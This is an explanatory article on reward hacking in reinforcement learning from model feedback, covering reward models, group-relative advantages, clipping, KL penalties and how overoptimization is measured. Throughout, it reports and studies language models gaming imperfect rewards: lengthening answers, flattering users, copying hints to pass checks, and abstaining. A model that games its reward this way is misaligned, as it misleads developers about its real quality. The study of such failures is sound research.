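# Reward hacking in reinforcement learning from model feedback: clipping compared with its alternatives

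## What are the policy, the reward and the update in this kind of training?

Reinforcement learning from model feedback is a stage in training language models. The model writes answers to prompts, a second model scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually do this after training the model to predict text from a very large corpus and fine-tuning it on example answers. The method suits tasks where people can recognize a good answer more easily than they can write a rule for one, such as summaries, advice or proofs in prose.

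The score is only an estimate of quality, and training adjusts the model thousands of times to raise it. The model can therefore learn to raise the score without giving better answers, which is called reward hacking. Developers have several ways to limit this. Clipping removes the incentive to change the model much in a single update. Other methods penalize large updates or distance from the starting model, favour solutions where the score is less sensitive to small changes, or cap the score itself. Some of these methods limit how fast the model changes and others limit how far it ends up from where it began, two effects that are easy to confuse.

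### One turn of the loop

The *policy* is the model being trained, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A language model generates one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

Each training step starts with a batch of prompts. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, and the scorer gives each response a number, the *reward*. The training program subtracts a baseline for the same prompt from each reward to get the *advantage*, which measures how much better or worse the response did than expected. The optimizer then updates the policy's weights to make responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

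The scale of training varies a good deal. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model for 300 steps, with 32 prompts per step and 8 responses to each prompt. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes a run of 10,400 updates, with 32 questions per update and 16 responses to each question.

### Where the score comes from

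Developers want to maximize true quality, but no program can measure it directly, so they maximize a *proxy reward* instead. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of proxy reward: trained reward models, language models acting as judges, and rule-based checks.

A *reward model* is itself a language model with its last layer replaced. Where the original layer produced probabilities for the next token, the new one produces a single number, which Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, read off at the last token of the response. The training data are comparisons: two responses to one prompt, and a label for the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links such choices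 to scores. If responses *a* and *b* have scores *r*(*a*) and *r*(*b*), the probability that a rater prefers *a* is

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

A one-point lead thus means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a two-point lead means an 88% chance. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the rater's choice. With a one-point lead, that loss is 0.31 if the rater chose the higher-scoring response and 1.31 if the rater chose the other.

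The predicted preference between two responses depends only on the difference between their scores, so adding ten points to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of worth. A reward of 4 can be interpreted only by comparing it with the rewards for other responses to the same prompt.

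Models can also act as raters. *DeepSeek-R1* used an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, to label the training pairs for its helpfulness reward model. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the order of the responses shuffled. The paper kept only pairs with a clear average difference and made sure that winning and losing responses had comparable lengths across the data, which left 66,000 pairs.

An *LLM judge* is an existing language model used without further training. The developer prompts it with the question, the response and some criteria, and turns its written verdict into a reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the judge gives a yes or no for each item of a rubric, and the reward is a weighted combination of these answers. A judge that also has the correct answer in its prompt is often called a *verifier*, and its task is narrower. In *From Accuracy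 to Robustness* (2025), the verifier is prompted only to check whether the response's final answer is mathematically equivalent to the known one, and to output 1 or 0.

Rule-based checks use a program instead of a model to compare the number in the answer box with the reference, or to run submitted code against test cases. Such a check is still a proxy, since a wrong argument can end in the right number, but persuasive wording can't make it accept a wrong number. Its usual error is to reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form. *From Accuracy to Robustness* reports that the recall of rule-based checkers fell below 0.6 on a set of questions with varied answer formats, which means they rejected more than 40% of correct answers. A model can recognize that two differently written answers agree, but its errors depend on wording, which the policy controls. For this reason, DeepSeek's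 developers did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks, having seen policies hack them in large-scale training.

### An everyday case of reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that leave true quality unchanged or lower it. A familiar example is making answers longer. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on question answering against a reward model built from human preferences. The average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230, and the reward rose. They then grouped answers into bins 20 tokens wide to measure how much the reward had improved among answers of similar length. Only 2% of the gain came from improvement within bins, and the rest came from the shift to longer answers.

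Longer answers can be better, so the growth in length alone is weak evidence of reward hacking. Singhal and colleagues also tried a variant of the same training with rescaled rewards. Its answers averaged 128 tokens and earned clearly less reward than the 230-token answers, but simulated raters still preferred them in 49% of head-to-head comparisons. The extra hundred tokens had raised the reward while barely improving the answers. The raters were language models and may have favored length, but that would have helped the longer answers. The effect also depends on the data. On technical questions from Stack Exchange, where answers were long to begin with, more than half of the gain in reward remained when answers of equal length were compared.

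Developers have since tried to train the bias towards long answers out of their reward models, with mixed success. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, pairing wrong answers with short and wordy versions of correct ones. All five had a length bias. An older model scored the wordy answers higher, while several newer ones had overcorrected and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. A policy trained against these newer models could presumably gain reward by giving shorter answers.

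### From scores to an update

The optimizer needs a direction in which to change the weights. Policy gradient methods find it by asking, for each sampled response, which small change in the weights would make that response more likely, and then multiplying this direction by the advantage. A good response pulls the policy towards itself, a bad one pushes it away, and the update is the average over all of them:

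$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[\, A(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\right]$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the response, *θ* the weights, *π* the policy and *A* the advantage. The quality of a response affects the update only through *A*, so if the scorer overrates a bad response, the update reinforces it as it would a good one.

Subtracting a baseline makes the estimate less noisy. It also fits rewards that carry only relative information, because ten points added to every response to a prompt drop out again. When the policy writes a group of *G* responses to the same prompt, the group itself can supply the baseline. The *group-relative advantage*, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), is the reward minus the group's mean, divided by its standard deviation:

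$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The *leave-one-out advantage* compares each response with the average of the others and does not divide by anything:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

Apart from the division, the two differ only by a constant factor, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows: the leave-one-out advantage is *G*/(*G* − 1) times the plain difference from the group mean. The division matters more. Take a group of eight responses that a judge marks 1 or 0, and use the sample standard deviation, as Lyu and colleagues do:

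| Judge's marks | Group-relative, marked 1 | Group-relative, marked 0 | Leave-one-out, marked 1 | Leave-one-out, marked 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 1, seven 0s | 2.47 | −0.35 | 1.00 | −0.14 |
| Six 1s, two 0s | 0.54 | −1.62 | 0.29 | −0.86 |

When only one of the eight responses to a hard prompt is marked correct, the group-relative formula gives it a very large advantage. This is useful if the response solved the problem, but the advantage is just as large if the judge marked it correct by mistake. When all eight responses receive the same mark, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update.

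Three algorithms recur in the literature. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO) for simulated robots and video games. PPO takes several optimization steps on each batch and uses clipping to limit how much they change the policy. Its baseline comes from an additional trained network. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps the clipping but drops that network and uses the group-relative advantage instead. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) brought REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) to language models. RLOO treats the whole response as one action and uses the leave-one-out advantage, and its basic form does not use clipping.

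### Three policies and two distances

Generating responses is slow, so developers like to make more than one update from each batch. After the first update, the policy differs slightly from the one that generated the responses. The *current policy* is the one whose weights are changing, and the *old policy* is the recent copy that generated the batch. Updates that use responses from an earlier version are *off-policy*. The usual correction weights each token by its *probability ratio*, which is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. Clipping acts on this ratio, which is 1 at the start of each batch and drifts as the current policy changes.

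The *reference model* is a third copy, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. It generates no responses during training, but is used to compute a penalty for how far the policy has moved from it. Ahmadian and colleagues note that it is not the same as the old policy. In the run that *DeepSeek-R1* describes, the policy generated 8,192 responses at a time, which the developers split across 16 updates, so the old policy was never more than 15 updates behind the current one. They replaced the reference model every 400 updates, so even though it changed during training, it could fall far behind the old policy.

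Two measures of distance between probability distributions come up again and again. *Total variation* is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) from *P* to *Q* is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

in units called nats. It is zero only when the distributions are identical, and it grows without limit as *Q* gives less and less probability to something that *P* produces often. Total variation never exceeds 1.

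Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5, and an update moves them to 0.6 and 0.4. The probability ratios are 1.2 and 0.8. The total variation distance is half the sum of the two absolute changes, or 0.1. The KL divergence from the new distribution to the old is 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8, about 0.0201 nats. In the other direction it is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4), about 0.0204 nats. The two directions give different values, but the difference is very small for small updates. Schulman and colleagues measured a KL divergence of about 0.02 after the first full PPO iteration on a simulated hopping robot. In language models the divergence adds up over tokens, so 0.02 nats at every position of a 200-token response comes to 4 nats for the whole response. A reported KL divergence is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows whether it is per token or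 per response.

The same model now makes two more moves of the same size, to 0.7/0.3 and then to 0.8/0.2. Each of the three moves is small relative to the old policy, with a total variation of 0.1 and a KL divergence from new to old of 0.020, 0.022 and 0.026 nats. But the total variation from the reference model, which is at 0.5/0.5, has reached 0.3, and the KL divergence from it has reached 0.193 nats, nearly ten times its value after the first move. A limit on the size of each move would have allowed all three. If the second move had instead gone back to 0.5/0.5, it would have been just as large, but the distance from the reference would have been zero.

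## How does a policy exploit an imperfect reward model?

A scoring error has no effect on training until the policy writes a response that triggers it. If the reward model overrates some kind of response, random sampling eventually produces one. That response scores higher than the rest of its group, so it gets a high advantage, and the ordinary update makes it and similar responses more likely. Later batches contain more of them, and the optimizer reinforces those too.

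Training samples so many responses that it can find even rare errors in the reward model. The training run for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, used about 5.3 million responses. A hack that the starting policy produced once in a million responses would appear about five times in such a run, even if its probability never rose.

### How one overrated response spreads

Suppose the policy writes eight responses to a hard prompt. Seven are honest attempts that fail and score 0. The eighth is a hack that the reward model mistakenly scores 1. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the hack's group-relative advantage is (1 − 0.125)/0.331, or about 2.65. Each of the others gets −0.125/0.331, or about −0.38. (The earlier table has 2.47 and −0.35 because it uses the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger.) The update pushes the policy towards the hack and away from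 all seven honest attempts, including any that nearly succeeded. As *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) points out, when a group contains only one success, that sample supplies the whole success signal, with no others to average out its noise.

To get a sense of the effect, treat the policy as a softmax choice between hacking and trying honestly, with a 12.5% chance of hacking. One gradient step on this group, with a step size of 1, raises that chance to about 22%. The next group of eight will then contain 1.7 hacks on average instead of one. As hacks become more common, the advantage of each one shrinks, but their combined push keeps growing until they fill half the group:

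| Hacks among eight responses | Advantage of each hack | Sum over all hacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| 2 | 1.73 | 3.46 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | 2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

Once every response is a hack, all the advantages are zero and training no longer corrects the policy. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reaches a similar result in a mathematical model of GRPO, where a 100% chance of earning the reward is almost always a fixed point, meaning that a policy that reaches it stays there. The calculation does not depend on whether the rewarded responses are any good.

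### When hacks displace correct answers

Usually some responses earn the reward by doing the task correctly. If one correct response and one hack both score 1 in a group of eight and the other six score 0, each of the two gets an advantage of 1.73, so the scores alone don't determine which kind of response will become dominant.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when hacking raises reward but lowers correctness. In RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), an automated check marks each response 1 or 0. They assume that the check accepts every correct response and also some wrong ones, which are the hacks. If the check accepts a response with probability *p*, and a share *q* of accepted responses are hacks, the probability that a response is correct is *p*(1 − *q*), which can fall while *p* rises. For example, if acceptance rises from 60%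 to 80% while the share of hacks rises from 30% to 60%, correctness falls from 42% to 32%.

For training that follows the exact gradient, the log-odds of the hacked share change at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = p(1-p)\left[(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2\right]$$

Each *s* is the direction in weight space that most quickly raises the log-probability of one group of responses: hacks (*H*), correct responses (*G*) or rejected responses (*N*). The term with *q* is never negative, and for given directions it grows as hacks become more common, so hacks speed up their own growth. The other term can have either sign. It is negative when learning to prefer correct responses to rejected ones also makes hacks less likely, and this can be enough to keep a small number of hacks from spreading. In simulations with a small set of possible responses, correctness fell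 throughout when hacks initially made up half of the accepted responses, rose and then fell when they made up 30%, and rose until the simulation ended when they made up 10%.

Moya and colleagues then trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, with GRPO. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table of rules, but the check covered only the last pair of the answer. Every prompt contained a hint with the right last pair and mistakes earlier, so copying the hint was a hack that passed the check with a wrong answer. After 20 rounds of 16 responses each, acceptance on test prompts rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The share of accepted responses that were hacks rose from 56.2% to 97.8%. All five random seeds showed the same pattern.

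The researchers had put copied hints into the model's fine-tuning examples, so this experiment is about how training amplifies a hack, not how it discovers one. It also shows that amplification does not require off-policy updates. Each batch supplied at most one optimizer step, so the current and old policies were identical whenever the program computed a gradient, and ratio clipping would have had no effect. The training also used no reference penalty.

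Nothing recorded during training would have revealed the problem, because the responses, rewards and gradients would have been the same if every accepted response had been correct. Moya and colleagues prove that no method using only this record is guaranteed to reduce hacks without also reducing correct responses. This includes any limit on updates that uses only the policy and the check's marks. Such a limit may still help on tasks where hacks need larger changes than correct answers do. In one of their simulations, hacks increased under gradient regularization. Adding new information through audits worked much better. Correctness reached 95.2% when they audited a random quarter of the language model's accepted responses and used the results to steer updates away from hacks.

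### Which scoring errors can a policy exploit?

Many scoring errors do not lead to hacking. Suppose a judge accepts one in ten wrong responses at random, and decides independently each time it sees the same response. A wrong response that is accepted gets a large advantage once, but similar responses mostly score 0 later, so the updates largely cancel out. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, concludes that random errors mostly delay learning, although they also lower the final result when there is a fixed training budget and a reference penalty. Wrong acceptances that the policy can trigger reliably are more dangerous, and lead to plateaus or collapse. Controlled experiments in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that the outcome depended on the type of systematic error. A scorer's overall accuracy is therefore only a rough guide to how well it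 will train a policy. *Checking the Checkers* mentions a checklist judge that was less accurate than specialized reward models but trained better policies.

A reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so its errors don't cancel out like this. In the simplest case, the score is the true quality *X* plus an independent error *Z*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show what happens when both are normally distributed. With both means at zero, the expected quality of a response with score *s* is

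$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If quality and error have equal variance, a score of 4 predicts a quality of only 2, because selecting for high scores also selects for lucky errors. Quality still rises with the score, only half as fast. This kind of error makes the reward overstate progress, but it can't explain why the gold reward eventually fell in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. (The formula assumes that extreme errors are very rare, and heavy-tailed errors can behave differently.)

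Reward models also learn to favour features that merely tend to accompany quality. Length is the familiar example, because informative answers are often long. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes similar biases towards bulleted lists, needless jargon and vague statements that touch on many aspects of a question. All five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested also had a significant bias towards agreeing with the user, though the four newer ones did much better than the older one.

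These features are hard to remove because they carry some information. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work in which two ways of reducing length bias made reward models worse at predicting preferences overall and more than doubled their failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. The paper argues that suppressing one feature can redirect the policy to others that still earn reward, such as flattery or a confident tone.

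A correlation may also hold for ordinary responses but fail for unusual ones. Longer answers might be better up to a few hundred words and worse after that, but a reward model trained only on short answers cannot learn this. Strings of brackets and tags that fool LLM judges are a more extreme case. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the problem to extrapolation and notes that it is harder to anticipate than selection for noise because behaviour can change sharply outside the familiar range. Gao and colleagues expected this problem to be the main reason the gold reward fell.

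Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *(N, K)-Puzzle*. They trained a model the size of GPT-2 to combine three or four numbers into a target, such as making 24 from 2, 3, 4 and 6. A program can check any answer, so they could compare a trained reward model with an exact reward. On familiar kinds of puzzle, picking the best of five answers by the reward model's score gave 60% accuracy, against 61.9% with the exact reward. On unfamiliar puzzles, picking the best of twenty gave 12.7% with the reward model and 26.9% with the exact reward.

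They then trained the policy with PPO. Accuracy kept rising with the exact reward, but with the reward model it rose for 2,500 steps and then fell below its starting level. In one hacked sample, the policy tried to make 24 and ended with 21 + 2 = 23. The reward model scored this at 4.2, while a correct solution to another puzzle got 6.0. PPO's clipping was active throughout, with limits 10% to 15% either side of a probability ratio of 1. The two runs had different settings, so they are not perfectly comparable. But the run with the exact reward had a learning rate ten times as high and did not collapse, so fast updates probably do not explain the fall on their own.

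### Why the easier reward wins

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) observe in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* that hacking occurs when exploiting a loophole is easier than doing the task. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) show that when training adds several rewards together, the same difference in difficulty can cause problems even if each reward is accurate.

Suppose a developer gives one point for a correct answer and one for a short answer. A quick guess is always short and is right 10% of the time, so it earns 1.10 points on average. Working through the problem gives a correct answer 91% of the time but a short one only 10% of the time, so it earns 1.01. Li and colleagues prove that the average GRPO update in this setup leads to guessing from any starting point, even if the policy starts out working through the problem nine times as often as it guesses. If true quality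 is 90% correctness and 10% brevity, the policy's average quality first rises, as responses that earn nothing disappear, and then falls to 0.19, compared with 0.83 for always working through the problem.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on hard mathematics problems with one reward for correctness and another for using fewer than 200 tokens. The model's answers shrank to nine tokens on average, and it solved 22.0% of test problems in at least one of four attempts, compared with 63.4% after training on correctness alone. The researchers also tried a deliberately faulty extra reward for any negative answer. Nearly all answers became negative, and the share of problems solved fell to 4.1%.

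Giving the extra reward less weight did not reliably prevent the collapse. When the reward for negative answers counted for only 10% of the total, Qwen3-4B avoided the collapse, but the smaller Qwen3-1.7B still gave negative answers 99.9% of the time. This happens because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If one response in eight earns 0.1 for being negative and the others earn 0, the division raises its advantage to 2.65, the same as if it had earned 1. Giving the extra reward only for correct answers worked better. With brevity as the extra reward, Qwen3-4B then solved 58.1% of problems, and its responses were 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone.

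Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, went further and left correctness out of the reward. They trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions using a formula that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length. Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, mainly because the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. They call this strategic abstention, and argue that never committing to an answer is the best response to such a reward. They acknowledge a simpler possible explanation, that the 256-token limit cut off many of the answers. The prompt asked for the answer at the end, and responses grew from 136 tokens to about 250. The result also comes from a single training run.

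The legal model got worse while staying close to the reference model. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, its accuracy on a smaller test set fell from 50% to 33%, while its logged KL divergence from the reference model stayed below 0.01. The evidence is mixed on whether hacks generally lie further from the reference model than honest improvements do, which matters for every method that limits distance. Wang and colleagues saw KL divergence rise in much the same way in models that hacked and models that didn't. But when Li and colleagues trained models on one reward at a time, their extra rewards for mathematics moved the policy 2.8 to 23 times as far per token as the correctness reward did.

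### What makes a reward hackable?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let *J*₁(*π*) be the average proxy reward of a policy *π*, and *J*₂(*π*) its average true reward. The two rewards are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies *π* and *π*′ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

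Moving from *π* to *π*′ would then raise the proxy reward and lower the true one. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are *unhackable*, and raising the proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

One example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, each worth one point when clean. A proxy reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms, but less true reward. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot doesn't choose which rooms to clean at random.

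A language model has more freedom, since it can shift the probabilities of its responses by any small amount. Skalse and colleagues prove that over all such policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. A proxy can therefore be hackable even if it ranks every response correctly. Suppose three responses have true values of 0, 1 and 3, and proxy scores of 0, 2 and 3. A policy that picks the worst and the best response equally often averages 1.5 on both. Switching to a policy that always picks the middle response raises the average proxy score to 2 but lowers the average true value to 1.

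The theorem also covers smaller sets of policies, provided that they leave room for small changes in every direction. The neighbourhood of the old policy or the reference model is such a set, so keeping the policy close to either one can't make an imperfect reward unhackable, though it can limit the damage.

A hackable reward does not always lead to hacking, because the definition ignores which policies training will reach. In the example with three responses, fully maximizing the proxy reward would lead to the truly best response. Skalse and colleagues call hackability "far from a guarantee of hacking" and describe their definition as arguably too strict.

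*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes defining hacking relative to a base policy, such as the model before training. A policy counts as hacking only if its true reward is lower than the base policy's. The choice of definition can therefore change which policies count as hacking. Qwen3-4B trained for correctness and brevity solved 22.0% of problems, far less than the version trained on correctness alone but well above the original model's 7.6%, so it would not count as hacking under this definition.

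## How is reward hacking measured, and what makes a comparison fair?

Researchers detect reward hacking by comparing the proxy reward with a *gold reward*, a second measure that isn't used in training. The gold reward may come from a larger reward model, a stronger judge or a set of known answers. It is needed because the proxy reward rises whether the policy improves or only learns to score higher. When the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls, this is called *overoptimization*. A method that only slows training will delay overoptimization, and researchers who run a short experiment can easily mistake the delay for prevention.

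### A large reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues set the pattern for these experiments in 2022. Measuring small changes in quality takes many human ratings, so they replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the labels, then optimized a policy against each proxy while recording both the proxy and gold scores. The gold score defines true quality here, so any disagreement between the two scores counts as an error in the proxy.

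They optimized with PPO, without a reference penalty in most runs, and with *best-of-n sampling*. Best-of-n samples *n* responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy's weights. Its KL divergence from the original policy is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or 5.9 nats for *n* = 1,000.

One test question was a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? Among 10 candidates, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was an answer about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, and the gold score rose to 0.55. Results for single questions are this erratic, and the pattern appears only in averages over many questions.

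On average, the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues described its course in terms of *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Reward is measured in standard deviations of the gold score, with the initial policy at 0. Each method has its own fitted values of *α* and *β*. Roughly, *α* measures how much quality the policy gains as it starts to move away from the initial policy, and *β* measures how quickly errors in the proxy reduce that gain.

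To find the peak of the curve for reinforcement learning, set its slope to zero:

$$\frac{dR}{dd} = \alpha - \beta \ln d - \beta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

Putting this back into the formula gives a peak reward of *β* times *d*. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.5, the gold reward peaks at 1.36, where *d* = *e* (about 2.72) and the KL divergence is 7.4 nats. By 55 nats the gain is gone. The peak is very sensitive to the coefficients. Lowering *β* to 0.4 moves the peak to 20 nats and raises the peak reward to 1.79.

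In the reinforcement learning experiments, *α* was nearly the same for every size of proxy reward model, while *β* decreased smoothly as the proxy grew. Policies trained against larger proxies could therefore move further from the initial policy and gain more gold reward before it began to fall. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

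Gao and colleagues chose their formula for best-of-*n* from data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to *n* = 60,000. Their formula for reinforcement learning is less well supported. They chose it after trying several forms, and it can't hold close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) fitted it to methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold reward. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in *d* did about as well. The evidence that the gold reward rises and then falls is therefore much better than the evidence for this particular logarithmic formula.

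### The penalty sweep and a remark about PPO

Gao and colleagues also varied the strength of a reference penalty, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. With a stronger penalty, the policy stopped moving away from the reference sooner, so its gold reward levelled off earlier. But at any given KL divergence, the gold reward was the same with or without the penalty, so they concluded that the penalty acted like early stopping. Penalized policies also had higher proxy reward at the same KL divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. Gao and colleagues warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they had mostly used PPO's default settings.

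In the same passage they pointed out that PPO already implicitly penalizes moving away from the old policy, which controls how fast the policy changes and so also slows its drift from the initial policy. They added that this seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit reference penalty, but they could not explain why.

The remark bears directly on clipping, but little evidence supports it. The experiments varied the size of the reward model, its training data, the size of the policy and the reference penalty, but not the strength of PPO's clipping, so no pair of runs isolates its effect. It is also unclear whether "less overoptimization" means a better gold reward at the same distance from the reference policy or just a shorter distance.

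### How much preference data the proxy had

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave better results, but they found no clean law for how much better. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. Let *M* be the number of comparisons, *K* the KL divergence the policy may use, *σ* the spread of gold rewards among responses, and *p* the share of all responses that are candidate answers to a given prompt. If gold rewards follow a normal distribution, the average gain over the starting policy is at most

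$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The bound combines two limits. A policy within *K* nats of its starting point can't select good responses strongly enough to gain more than *σ*√(2*K*). *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different responses, so the data can't support a gain larger than that of the best relevant response among them.

The useful KL budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so collecting a hundred times as many increases it by about 4.6 nats. If every response were relevant to every prompt, increasing the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 would raise the ceiling by about 24%.

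Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, lines in √(ln *M*) and ln *M* fit almost equally well, explaining 99.2% and 99.0% of the variation in peak gold reward, while a line in *M* explained only 57.1%. The tests used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses without training a policy, so the law is untested for PPO or GRPO. The bound describes the best result anyone could get from the data. It levels off instead of falling, so it doesn't describe what happens to a policy optimized too far against the proxy.

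No particular KL divergence is safe in general, because the KL divergence at which the gold reward peaks depends on the reward model and the data used to train it. Comparing the positions of two methods' peaks is therefore meaningful only if both methods optimize against the same reward model.

### How a slow method can look robust

Suppose two training methods follow the same curve, with *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.5, but *d* grows by 1 every 100 steps under the fast method and every 300 steps under the slow one. Steady growth like this is roughly what Gao and colleagues found in their PPO runs without a penalty, where the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so *d* grew roughly in proportion to the steps.

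| Comparison | Fast method | Slow method |
|---|---|---|
| After 600 steps | KL 36, gold reward 0.62 | KL 4, gold reward 1.31 |
| At a KL divergence of 4 | gold reward 1.31 (step 200) | gold reward 1.31 (step 600) |
| Best checkpoint in 600 steps | gold reward 1.36 (step 272) | gold reward 1.31 (step 600) |
| Best checkpoint without a step limit | gold reward 1.36 (step 272) | gold reward 1.36 (step 815) |

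The slow method is no more robust than the fast one, even though it has more than twice the gold reward after 600 steps. The fast method reached the same point at step 200, and the slow method's gold reward will fall to 0.62 if training continues to step 1,800. Comparing the best checkpoints within 600 steps would even slightly favour the fast method, because the slow one has not yet reached its peak.

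Anything that makes the policy move less per step can produce this effect, including a lower learning rate or a tighter clipping range. The slow method may still be useful to a developer who has to fix the number of steps in advance and can't measure true quality during training. But stopping the fast run at step 200 would give the same model with a third of the training. A method that really resists hacking has to reach a higher peak gold reward, or lose less of it for the same amount of optimization.

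### Matching by steps, distance or proxy reward

Comparing methods at the same number of training steps shows which works best on a fixed training budget, but it doesn't separate how fast a method learns from how well it resists reward hacking. The comparison is most informative when the learning rate is tuned separately for each method and the runs continue well past the peak.

Comparing two methods at the same KL divergence removes the difference in speed if both move the policy along similar paths. Gao and colleagues found clean trends in KL divergence within each method, but advised against using it to compare methods. PPO needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or the same deterioration. Lambert also notes that training methods differ in how much KL divergence they produce.

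KL divergence counts every change in the policy, whether or not it affects quality, so a policy that has learned a serious hack can have a lower divergence than one that has changed harmlessly. If the reference model opens half its answers with "Sure" and half with "Certainly", a policy that always opens with "Sure" has a divergence of 0.69 nats, though its answers are no better or worse. If the reference model uses a hack once in a thousand answers, a policy that uses it once in ten has a divergence of only 0.37 nats.

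This makes KL divergence an especially awkward measure for comparing clipping with a reference penalty. The penalty discourages all drift from the reference model, including harmless drift, so it can lower the KL divergence without removing any hacks.

Proxy reward is a third option, and its advantage is that training maximizes it directly. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, PPO and best-of-n looked much more alike, though PPO at first needed more proxy reward to reach the same gold reward and later reached a higher peak. If a method caps or reshapes the reward during training, the comparison has to use the original score so that both runs are on the same scale.

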